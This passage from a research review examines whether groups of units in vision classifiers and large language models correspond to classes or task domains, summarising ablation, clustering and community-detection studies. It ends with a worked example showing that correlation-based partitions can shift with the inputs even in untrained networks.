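If the real groups were no different from random ones, F would be about 0.98. A group ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum and a group ranked last adds 0.03, so F can be high even if most groups are unremarkable. If half the groups ranked first and the other half last, F would be 1.86.

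The ranges below cover four ways of forming the clusters:

| Network | Drop in accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
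| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | – |

More groups were important than expected by chance, although the typical group was not always more important than a random one. In ResNet-18, removing a group did slightly less damage on average than removing a random one. Redundancy could explain part of the importance. If a cluster consists of units that are near copies of each other, removing it leaves no copies, while removing a random group usually leaves some copies of everything.

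The results for classes are much more negative. On average, removing a real group produced a smaller difference between classes than removing a random group, in all five networks and with all four ways of clustering. In principle, this could happen because many of the real groups did little damage of any kind. But in VGG-16, the real groups did more total damage than random ones and still produced smaller differences. (With 1,000 classes, the difference depends entirely on the two most extreme ones, so it's a rather crude measure.)

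This result counts against a one-to-one match between groups and classes, and also against groups that each serve only some of the classes. A group that served five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and none of the others, for example, would also produce a large difference between classes. The clusters therefore seem to contribute fairly evenly to many classes. The main exception is the VGG network on CIFAR-10. When the researchers clustered its weights across the whole network, F for the difference between classes was 2.12, so a few groups may have been unusually class-specific. But the average difference was well below that for random groups, so the typical group was not class-specific.

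Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups are coherent with respect to input features but not class labels, though they note that their method can't identify the features.

The evidence for coherence is also uneven. In VGG-16, a single image activated the real groups roughly 9 to 16% more strongly than random ones, but in the small convolutional network the real groups did about the same as random ones or slightly worse. The strongest results came from clustering the CIFAR-10 network by activation. This is a little circular, because units whose activations rise and fall together should be easy to activate with one image.

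Vision models without specialised groups of units can still separate content from style in subspaces, as Saha and colleagues found.

### Responding to a class and affecting the answer

As described earlier, Lange and colleagues found little agreement between MNIST groups based on how units respond and groups based on what units affect. This is another reason to doubt that one partition could match the classes.

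The group of units that responds to sevens may not be the group that makes the network answer "7". For example, suppose two units both respond to a vertical stroke in the middle of the image, but the next layer uses one as evidence for a 1 and the other as evidence against a 0. A partition by response puts them together because they respond to the same digits, but a partition by effect may separate them.

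Partitions based on measures of response came to agree with each other only through training, whereas much of the agreement among partitions based on measures of effect was already present in random networks. Lange and colleagues point out that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution. Recognising a digit doesn't obviously break down into subtasks, so the lack of a match may reflect the task as much as the networks.

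### Weights that serve only one class

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that researchers should look at weights instead of units. A unit can carry signals for two functions that use different weights, much as one wire can carry different messages. Their method finds the weights that a network needs for a chosen subtask:

1. Freeze the trained network and give every weight a 90% probability of staying.
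2. Switch weights on and off at random according to these probabilities, run the subtask, and adjust the probabilities to reduce errors. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight tends to stay only if the subtask needs it.
3. Keep the weights with a final probability above 50% and remove the rest. The resulting pattern of kept and removed weights is called a mask.

The researchers trained one mask on all of CIFAR-10 and ten more masks, each trained with one class left out. They kept the output layer's weights for the missing class, so the network could still give that answer. Accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other nine barely changed. This happened in both a simple convolutional network and ResNet-110, a much deeper one.

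So these classifiers have weights that matter for only one class. This can be compatible with the results of Hod and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. Hod and colleagues formed groups of whole units without labels, while Csordás and colleagues used the labels to search through individual weights. A channel can serve all ten classes and still have some incoming weights that matter only for airplanes.

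The mask experiment may also exaggerate the separation. When a mask is trained without airplanes, misclassifying them doesn't increase the loss, and removing weights that sometimes make the network mistake a bird for an airplane can even lower it. Training may therefore remove some weights that could have been useful for the other classes.

The errors suggest that classes also share features. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The remaining weights presumably still detected the blue, but not the features that distinguish airplanes from other things seen against it.

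### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether networks use different weights for different functions, and the same weights when they need one function twice. A network that added or multiplied two numbers used different weights for the two operations to some extent. The operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

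Reuse was much rarer. Another network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d. It could have used one set of weights for both sums, but it learned addition twice. Removing the weights for a + b from a feed-forward network reduced its accuracy on a + b from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on c + d was still 94%. Removing the weights for c + d had the reverse effect.

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. It shows that the copies are separate, but someone who didn't know the task might conclude that the network performs two different operations. Similarly, if removing some weights harms only one image class, those weights could be that class's own copy of a function that other classes also use. They don't necessarily detect a feature unique to that class.

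The result was similar on a version of MNIST in which each task scrambled the pixels differently. The network learned a new first layer for each task, and the later layers could have stayed the same because only the pixel order changed. But new tasks shared few weights with old ones until the network ran out of free weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that standard networks have difficulty sending different inputs to the same weights, so relearning a function is easier than reusing it.

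### Faces, bodies, scenes and words

Groups correspond better to broad categories than to single classes. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks largely divided into one system for faces and another for objects, although their design did not require separate parts. They are closer to the multi-task networks than to an MNIST classifier, because telling people apart and naming objects are different tasks.

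Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also removed the separate tasks. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional design, on ImageNet photographs without labels. The network only had to produce similar lists of numbers for altered versions of the same photograph, while making the numbers in each list as independent as possible.

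The researchers looked for specialised units using a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and selected the units that responded significantly more to one category than to the others. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% of units did, but their preferences were much weaker and did not carry over to a new set of pictures.

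For the ablations, Prince and colleagues trained a set of output weights to name the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the network's description of an image. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five guesses, which happened 61.5% of the time. They then removed all the units that preferred one kind of picture:

| Units removed | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
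| Faces | Dog breeds, and objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Bodies | Animals and clothing |
| Scenes | Places and large objects |
| Words | Insects, and objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it harmed most. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories with one set of images and measured the damage with another, so they did not just pick the largest random drops. Removing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern across categories. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that single ablations can mislead even when they give a double dissociation, but the control with random groups makes this result fairly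 convincing.

The groups still don't correspond to ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no "face" class, and the face units helped the network recognize many breeds of dog. They appear to detect features that human faces share with other things in the photographs. Removing a group tended to reduce accuracy most on the categories that had activated it most strongly in the intact network, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. So in this network, unlike in the small MNIST classifiers, how strongly a group responded to a category was a reasonable guide to the effect of removing it.

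Prince and colleagues chose their four groups using pictures of the categories they were interested in, and most units in the late layer belonged to none of the groups. That may be why they found selective damage, while Hod and colleagues, who clustered units without such pictures, mostly did not. Prince and colleagues also removed each group from many layers at once, which gives the rest of the network fewer ways to compensate.

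### Classes built from several groups

More recent work mostly assumes that a class involves several groups. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) start from the output for one class and work backwards. For each unit, they collect the pieces of images that activate it most strongly. They then estimate which units in the previous layer most influence that response, and group units that respond to similar pieces. This gives a tree for each class, with the class at the top and groups for various visual features below it.

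A unit can respond to several unrelated features, so the tree gives it a separate link for each one. This describes shared units better than a single label such as "dog unit" would. But the tree can't show whether groups correspond to classes or to features, because Cao and colleagues define a group by its visual features and build a separate tree for every class.

The newest results come from *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, which divided a layer into 4, 8 or 16 modules in advance and made them compete during training, so that only the most active one processed each image. Among the 100 ImageNet classes used, those from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, ended up in the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. With more modules, the categories split into finer ones. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage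 point of an ordinary network's.

Sixteen modules can't match 100 classes one to one, and a penalty kept the modules about equally used, so each had to handle several classes. The rule for choosing a module never used the labels, so the training did not dictate which classes would share a module. The match with broad categories is therefore a real finding, but the modules may have sorted the images by appearance, since pictures within a category, such as dogs, also look alike.

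## Do language models use separate groups of neurons for different kinds of task?

Large language models use partly separate groups of neurons for different kinds of task. The neurons with the largest effect on one task tend to matter for similar tasks too, and much less for other kinds of task, at least when the kinds are as broad as grammar and arithmetic. But these neurons are a tiny fraction of the model, and the overlap between different kinds of task grows as neurons with smaller effects are counted. When researchers search for groups without choosing tasks first, they mostly find groups with much narrower functions, such as completing a common phrase.

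### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The best evidence for separate groups comes from Han and colleagues. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers). The 46 tasks belong to four domains:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of a made-up word.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs.
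- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as deciding whether an object will float or sink.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels or whether their behaviour is acceptable.

The researchers used a task only if the model got both paired inputs right at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One model passed all 46 tasks, and the weakest model passed 35.

Each task's top neurons were the 0.1% with the highest estimated effect on the answer. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 12.9%). Two tasks in different domains shared about 6% (a Jaccard overlap of 3.0%), which is still far more than chance predicts.

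When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.78. Most of the top neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and late layers, and only language also has many in the early layers.

In the ablations, replacing the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they didn't.

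| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence for separate neurons is clearest for language. Replacing the language neurons barely affected the reasoning tasks, and replacing the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. Since replacing each group also damaged tasks in its own domain, this is a double dissociation between language and the other domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Replacing the social neurons affected social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p =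 0.074). The damage to social tasks also did not differ significantly between replacing social neurons and replacing other neurons (p = 0.146).

The average drop of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest drop of any domain. Its 20 tasks also make up 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar. For example, one is to add or subtract two numbers written as digits, and another is to do the same with numbers written as words, so we would expect them to share neurons. Overlap between arithmetic and code is more informative, and Han and colleagues report that these pairs also share substantially more neurons than pairs from different domains.

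### How far the separation extends

The domains look much less separate when the selection is larger than 0.1%. The overlaps in this table are averages over all six models. The ablation results come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
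|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5% of neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of only 2.6%. Most of the 10.2% overlap must therefore come from neurons that contribute to tasks in different domains. There are probably a small number of fairly specialised neurons with strong effects and a much larger number of shared neurons with weaker effects.

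The size of the loss also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving a neuron the activation it would have on the paired input removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method caused a loss of 5.6 to 32.9 points within a domain, while setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation caused a loss of only 1.5 to 8.5 points. Even then, the loss in other domains was always below one point, so the loss is larger within the domain whichever method is used. But the model lost only about two points on physical reasoning when its top physical neurons were fixed at their averages, so it clearly has other ways to solve most of the problems.

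The researchers also illustrated the damage in ordinary writing by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Setting the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero instead left its sentences well formed but made its conclusions wrong. This is only one question, and the selection was 50 times as large as in the main experiment.

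### Is it only the wording?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. If neurons respond to these words, two tasks could activate the same neurons without requiring any of the same reasoning.

The paired inputs rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because a neuron that responds to any text about physical objects would have about the same activation on both inputs, and its score would be close to zero. But neurons that respond to the difference between the inputs could still be processing it in a fairly superficial way.

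Han and colleagues therefore checked whether they could recover the four domains from the prompts alone. They measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways and clustered the tasks each time, just as they had done with the neurons:

| Measure of similarity | Match with the four domains (ARI) |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF: which words the prompts contain, with more weight on rarer words | 0.12 |
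| GloVe: average of fixed word vectors, based on which words tend to occur together | 0.36 |
| SBERT: vectors from a model trained to judge whether sentences are similar in meaning | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings, before the first block | 0.04 |
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |

They also fitted a regression to all 1,035 pairs of tasks:

overlap = β × (same domain) + γ × (similarity of prompts) + constant

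If similar prompts fully explained the overlap, β would be about zero. It was significant with all four measures of similarity: 0.47 with GloVe, 0.42 with the Qwen embeddings, 0.38 with TF-IDF and 0.14 with SBERT. So the neurons contain information about the domains that the prompts don't. But β was much smaller with SBERT, which probably captures the meaning of a sentence best. A good part of the overlap may therefore reflect meaning, and a better measure of meaning could lower β further.

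These comparisons also don't account for the answers. Arithmetic problems and several of the coding tasks have numbers as answers, and the scores come from the last token before the answer, so some of the shared neurons might just help the model produce numbers. Comparing arithmetic only with coding tasks that return a word, such as picking "apple" from a list of fruit, could test this.

Another test used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can represent the meanings of ordinary words but can't do most of the tasks. It got both inputs right on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The three low scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. Its top neurons showed a division between language and the three kinds of reasoning, but no clear division among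 those three. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but this ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05) without the language tasks.

Han and colleagues conclude that the divisions appear only when a model can do the tasks, and that the prompts and the method don't create them automatically. The second conclusion seems right, but GPT-2 is not an ideal control for meaning. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the model respond differently to the two inputs, and GPT-2 mostly responds to them in the same way. The neurons' scores on reasoning tasks may therefore be mostly noise, and neurons selected from noisy scores would overlap little even if GPT-2 had separate neurons for physical and social *topics*.

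A more convincing test would separate topic from reasoning within a capable model. For example, "Six ducks float on a pond and two fly away" could be followed by a question about how many are left or one about whether an iron duck would float. If the model used its arithmetic neurons for the first question and its physical reasoning neurons for the second, the shared topic could not explain the difference.

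### What the choice of tasks builds in

Han and colleagues chose their domains because separate networks support them in the human brain, and they conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. This conclusion requires tasks in the same domain to share neurons in the models and to share a network in the brain. The experiments measured only the models. The researchers acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested against brain activity, so the domain given to these tasks is a hypothesis based on what each brain network generally does.

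The choice of tasks also makes a clear result more likely. Each task was meant to represent one domain, so the collection has few that combine domains, such as guessing whether someone will drop a hot pan. It also leaves out translation and recalling facts about history. With more tasks like these, the four clusters might be less distinct or turn out to be part of a larger set. The clustering could not have revealed this, because the researchers fixed the number of clusters at four.

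Other ways of dividing the tasks might also fit. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The ARI for a division by template or by type of answer would be a useful comparison with the ARI for the division by brain network.

Still, the choice of tasks did not guarantee the outcome. When the researchers shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, the difference in overlap was almost never as large as with the real labels (p < 0.0001). The six models also largely agreed on which pairs of tasks overlap most, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. It is still uncertain whether a division into four domains, as in the brain, is the best description of the pattern or just one that fits well.

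### Earlier experiments with chosen functions

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) started from known functions before today's largest models existed. It studied two Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer has a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several blocks of neurons, called experts, and use only one of them for each token. T5 has no experts, so the researchers grouped its neurons after training, based on correlations between neurons.

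They tested how well each neuron's activation could predict 576 distinctions of three kinds: which sense of a word a sentence used, whether a statement of fact was true, and the right answer in standard language tasks. They then looked for groups of neurons, called experts, that contained more of the best neurons for one kind of distinction than expected by chance. For the language tasks, 12.0% of T5's groups qualified, compared with 0.7% of random groups of the same size and even fewer in an untrained model. For word senses, the relative difference was much smaller, at 33.8% compared with 25.2% of random groups.

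About 3% of T5's groups of neurons were chosen for how well they predicted the answers in four language tasks. Adding noise to these groups lowered accuracy by almost 30%, to roughly the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of neurons chosen one by one did less damage, which suggests that the neurons in a group work together. But performance also fell on five other tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, so the groups seem to serve language tasks in general rather than one task each.

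The results for Switch Transformer were weaker. Zhang and colleagues restricted its last four layers either to the experts associated with a task or to other experts, and then trained it further on the task. The average score was 74.5 with the associated experts and 72.8 with the others, so the choice of experts made little difference after this training.

They also followed both models through training. The ranking of experts by how well they predicted each distinction was fairly stable after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons didn't stabilize until about 75%. Averages over many neurons fluctuate less, but random groups of neurons also took longer to stabilize than the experts did. So each group's role seems to be roughly set before the roles of its individual neurons are.

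Groups can also follow much finer distinctions than tasks. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT, another early Google model, represents grammatical features. They gave it sentences such as "He smiles", "He smiled" and "Who smiles?", and estimated how much each feature contributed to the differences in a layer's activity. The importance of tense peaked in layer 5, while the subject's person ("I" or "he") became significant only from layer 7. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature barely changed from layer to layer.

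When the researchers clustered the 768 units of layer 5 by the features that best explained their activity, they found clusters in which a single feature dominated. These units are coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here. The clusters also show what the units respond to rather than what they do. (Features can be just as separate in subspaces that don't line up with individual units.)

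Han and colleagues describe an earlier study closer to their own, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find neurons that respond selectively to language and showed that language tasks depend on them. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

### Searching without choosing the tasks first

All these experiments could find groups only for functions that the researchers had thought of. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, published a search that works the other way round. They looked for neurons that often matter at the same time, and asked only afterwards what the groups do. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and the method has four steps:

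1. Give the model about ten million extracts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each one, estimate every neuron's effect on the next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's top prediction, and keep the five neurons with the largest effects in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
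3. Divide the resulting graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, an improved version of Louvain. Do this at six levels of detail and keep the communities with up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on another ten million extracts.

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

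D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions don't change. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

A community passes on an extract if it meets three conditions in at least one of its layers. Removing the community has to change the prediction by at least 0.7, so the community is necessary. Removing all the neurons in those layers also has to change it by at least 0.7, so the layers themselves matter. And removing all of them *except* the community has to change it by no more than 0.2, so the community is sufficient within those layers. (The last two ablations spare a handful of neurons that matter for more than a fifth of all extracts.)

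One community contains six neurons that help the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Across 8,000 extracts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a median of 0.053.

Removing all the neurons in those layers except the four did less damage, with a median of 3.15, than removing only the six. Perhaps the other neurons in these layers push the model towards words that don't fit "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

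The six neurons are also largely redundant. When Shilov and colleagues kept the community and removed its members one at a time, the average divergence never rose above 0.07. They compare this to voting, since several neurons support the same result and none decides it alone. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

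### How much of the model's work the communities explain

The search found thousands of communities, but they passed the tests on only 10.3% of the new extracts. This share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass across at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass across at least twelve. Even on the extracts where communities passed, they explain only part of the prediction, because the model's other layers remain intact.

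Some of this coverage would arise by chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons between communities, leaving the sizes and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of extracts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

The remaining 90% of extracts don't rule out other groups in the model. The method looks only at the last token of each extract, so it misses neurons that act on earlier tokens. It also assigns each neuron to a single community at each level of detail, even if the neuron has several functions. An extract can also fail because no particular set of layers matters much for that prediction. But even a better search might not find small groups for most predictions.

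To see what the communities do, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 of them into eight classes. They gave it examples of the studied model's predictions with and without each community.

| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting, such as closing brackets | 9.3% | 19.4% |
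| Topics, such as football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be wrong or too broad. Even so, most of these groups help with a small, frequent part of writing text, and very few resemble a domain such as physical reasoning. The groups that deal with grammar are less narrow. There are few of them, but each applies to many extracts.

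This doesn't contradict the division into four domains, since the two studies looked at different things. Most of the extracts are ordinary text, where the next word rarely depends on whether something floats. The communities also have at most 128 neurons, whereas Han and colleagues selected at least 1,311 per task. A set that large could contain many small groups, and the sets for two tasks might overlap because the tasks use some of the same groups.

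The communities for arithmetic fit this idea. One group of 42 neurons contributes to explicit multiplication, finding the factors of a number and converting kilometres into miles. As Shilov and colleagues recount, Feucht and colleagues (2026) had already found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that add numbers, both in ordinary sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. These results look a lot like those from the recurrent networks with 20 tasks, where groups corresponded to operations that several tasks share. To check whether overlap between tasks generally comes from shared operations, one could test whether the neurons that two tasks share belong to just a few communities.

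### Groups based on activity

Two other recent studies grouped units by their activity, without first estimating each unit's effect on the output. Both found groups that relate to the type of text, but neither shows that the groups have separate functions.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They divided the neurons and the texts into K groups at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with a group of texts. The algorithm moves neurons and texts between groups to maximise the product of two scores. One is the average activity of neurons on their matching texts, and the other is higher when the groups are closer in size.

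The researchers had a language model summarise the texts that activated each module most strongly. The modules had recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these three subjects appeared at K = 10, 15 and 20, and became more specific as K increased. For example, a general writing module at K = 10 became separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing at K = 20.

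These subjects are a real finding, because the algorithm had no information about what the texts were about. However, the method itself imposes the separation between modules, because it puts every neuron and every text into exactly one group. Yu and colleagues adopted this rule to simplify the problem, and meant each neuron's group to represent its main function. The modules would look just as separate if most neurons contributed to several subjects.

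They also tested whether the average activity of each module was enough to identify a text's category. With ten modules in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for groups from ordinary k-means, so the new method did slightly better. It would be useful to know how well random groups do, since averages over thousands of neurons could reveal a lot about a text even if the groups meant nothing.

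The groups may reflect words and symbols more than the task, as they may in the test of GPT-2 with nine sentences. Yu and colleagues average each neuron's activity over a whole text, and programs are full of brackets and keywords that rarely appear elsewhere, so a module for programming might simply respond to those. The paper includes no ablations to test whether the model needs this module to write programs.

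Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, did remove the groups of units they found. They found them with independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging that treats recorded activity as a mixture of independent signals and tries to separate them. The units most strongly involved in one signal form a "functional network", and a unit can belong to several networks. The units are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, so they are again not neurons in the usual sense.

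The researchers derived ten template networks from a large sample of texts, then looked for similar ones in new texts of four types. In Qwen2.5-3B, some templates clearly depended on the type. The counts below are the numbers of matching networks:

| Template | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
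| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 59 |

Template 7 was common in all four types, template 10 in everything except code, and templates 8 and 2 almost only in code. This suggests a division between code and ordinary language, with some units active in both. But the other models did not show this pattern. GPT-2's templates mostly appeared in all four types. In ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese model, half of the templates had no matches and the other half had only a few. Liu and colleagues think larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them. It is also possible that the method doesn't find stable groups in these models.

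GPT-2 sorted news articles by subject with 86% accuracy. Removing all ten networks, which made up less than 2% of the units, lowered accuracy to 56%, while removing a random 15% of units lowered it only to 85%. Removing a single network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57%, but removing another of 37 units barely changed it.

However, removing the ten networks also lowered GPT-2's performance on seven other tasks. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on most tasks fell to exactly zero, even on tasks with only two possible answers. Guessing would get about half of those right, so Qwen2.5-3B must have stopped producing usable answers. These units are evidently important, but the damage is too general to show that any network serves a particular kind of task. Evidence for that would be that removing one network, such as template 8, makes the model worse at code but not at news.

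### Groups that don't match human skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) report the most negative result in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They studied whether skills that psychologists would group together depend on the same parts of a model, using two versions of Llama 2 and a related model, Vicuna. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer.

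Researchers collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list the skills that each question requires, such as planning or working memory. For each set, they removed the weights that seemed least important for answering the questions and recorded how much of each weight matrix was left. Two skills were strongly linked if the questions that require them depended on the same matrices.

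The researchers used the Louvain algorithm to divide the skills into communities, then compared these with standard categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The ARI was between about −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and every amount of pruning, so the communities matched the categories no better than random groups would.

This result and the ARI of 0.78 for the four domains could easily both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because the methods are so different. A weight matrix in these models contains millions of weights. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same layers, so an analysis of whole matrices would tend to miss the separation between the domains. The links between skills also depend on which skills ChatGPT listed together. If most questions that require planning also require working memory,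 the two skills will be strongly linked regardless of how the model works.

Bhandari and colleagues also used the communities of matrices, which were associated with different skills, to guide further training. They trained the models on questions that needed particular skills, updating either the matching community, a random selection of matrices of the same size, or all the matrices. Training the matching community changed its weights the most but did not clearly improve accuracy more than training the random selection, and training all the matrices worked best. If each skill depended on its own set of matrices, training the matching community should have worked better than training the random selection. The result makes more sense if the neurons for different skills are mixed within the same matrices.

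## How much of a match could appear without learned task structure?

Much of a match could appear without learned task structure if a match only means that different groups are active for different inputs, or that a group responds to a recognisable subject. Networks with random weights can show both. It is harder to get a result where ablating a group damages some tasks and spares others, because an untrained network can't perform any of the tasks.

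### Different inputs, different groups

Suppose a layer has no activation function, so its activations are h = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is the table of weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal contains the variance of each input, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. The covariance matrix of the units is then

Cov(h) = W Σ Wᵀ

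where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The correlations between units therefore depend on the inputs as well as on the weights. (The earlier formula for r_ij, which contains only weights, is the special case where the inputs are independent and vary equally.)

Three units and two independent inputs are enough to show the effect:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = x₁ − x₂
h₃ = −x₁ + x₂

| Input that varies | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 2 and 3 | Groups |
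|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ | +1 | −1 | −1 | {1,2}, {3} |
| Only x₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 | {1,3}, {2} |

If both inputs vary, with variances s₁ and s₂, the correlation between units 1 and 2 is (s₁ − s₂)/(s₁ + s₂), and the correlation between units 1 and 3 is the same number with the opposite sign. So unit 1 switches groups when x₂ varies more than x₁.

Suppose x₁ varies in task A and x₂ varies in task B. Two partitions from the same task have an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1, and two from different tasks have −0.5. The task can be determined from the partition every time, even though the network is untrained.

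Using absolute values would hide the change in this example, because all three units would form one group in both tasks, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. If the units are instead x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, no correlation is negative, so taking absolute values has no effect. When x₁ has a variance of 1 and the other inputs have variances of 0.1, units 1 and 2 correlate at 0.91, and both correlate with unit 3 at 0.21. If x₂ has the large variance instead, units 1 and 3 are the strongly correlated pair.

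Activation functions don't remove the effect either. When a unit's activity varies only a little, its activation function roughly multiplies the variation by the function's slope, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. Units with a slope of zero stop varying. Since different inputs can switch off different units, the partition can also change in this way without any training.

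The two context tasks in Yang and colleagues' 20-task network avoid most of this problem because they can use identical stimuli and differ only in the rule input. The rule input is constant during a trial, so in a linear layer it would have no effect on the correlations. But with a nonlinear activation function, even random weights from the rule input could switch units on or off. Identical stimuli make a comparison much fairer, but it still needs an untrained control.

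### Groups in networks with random weights

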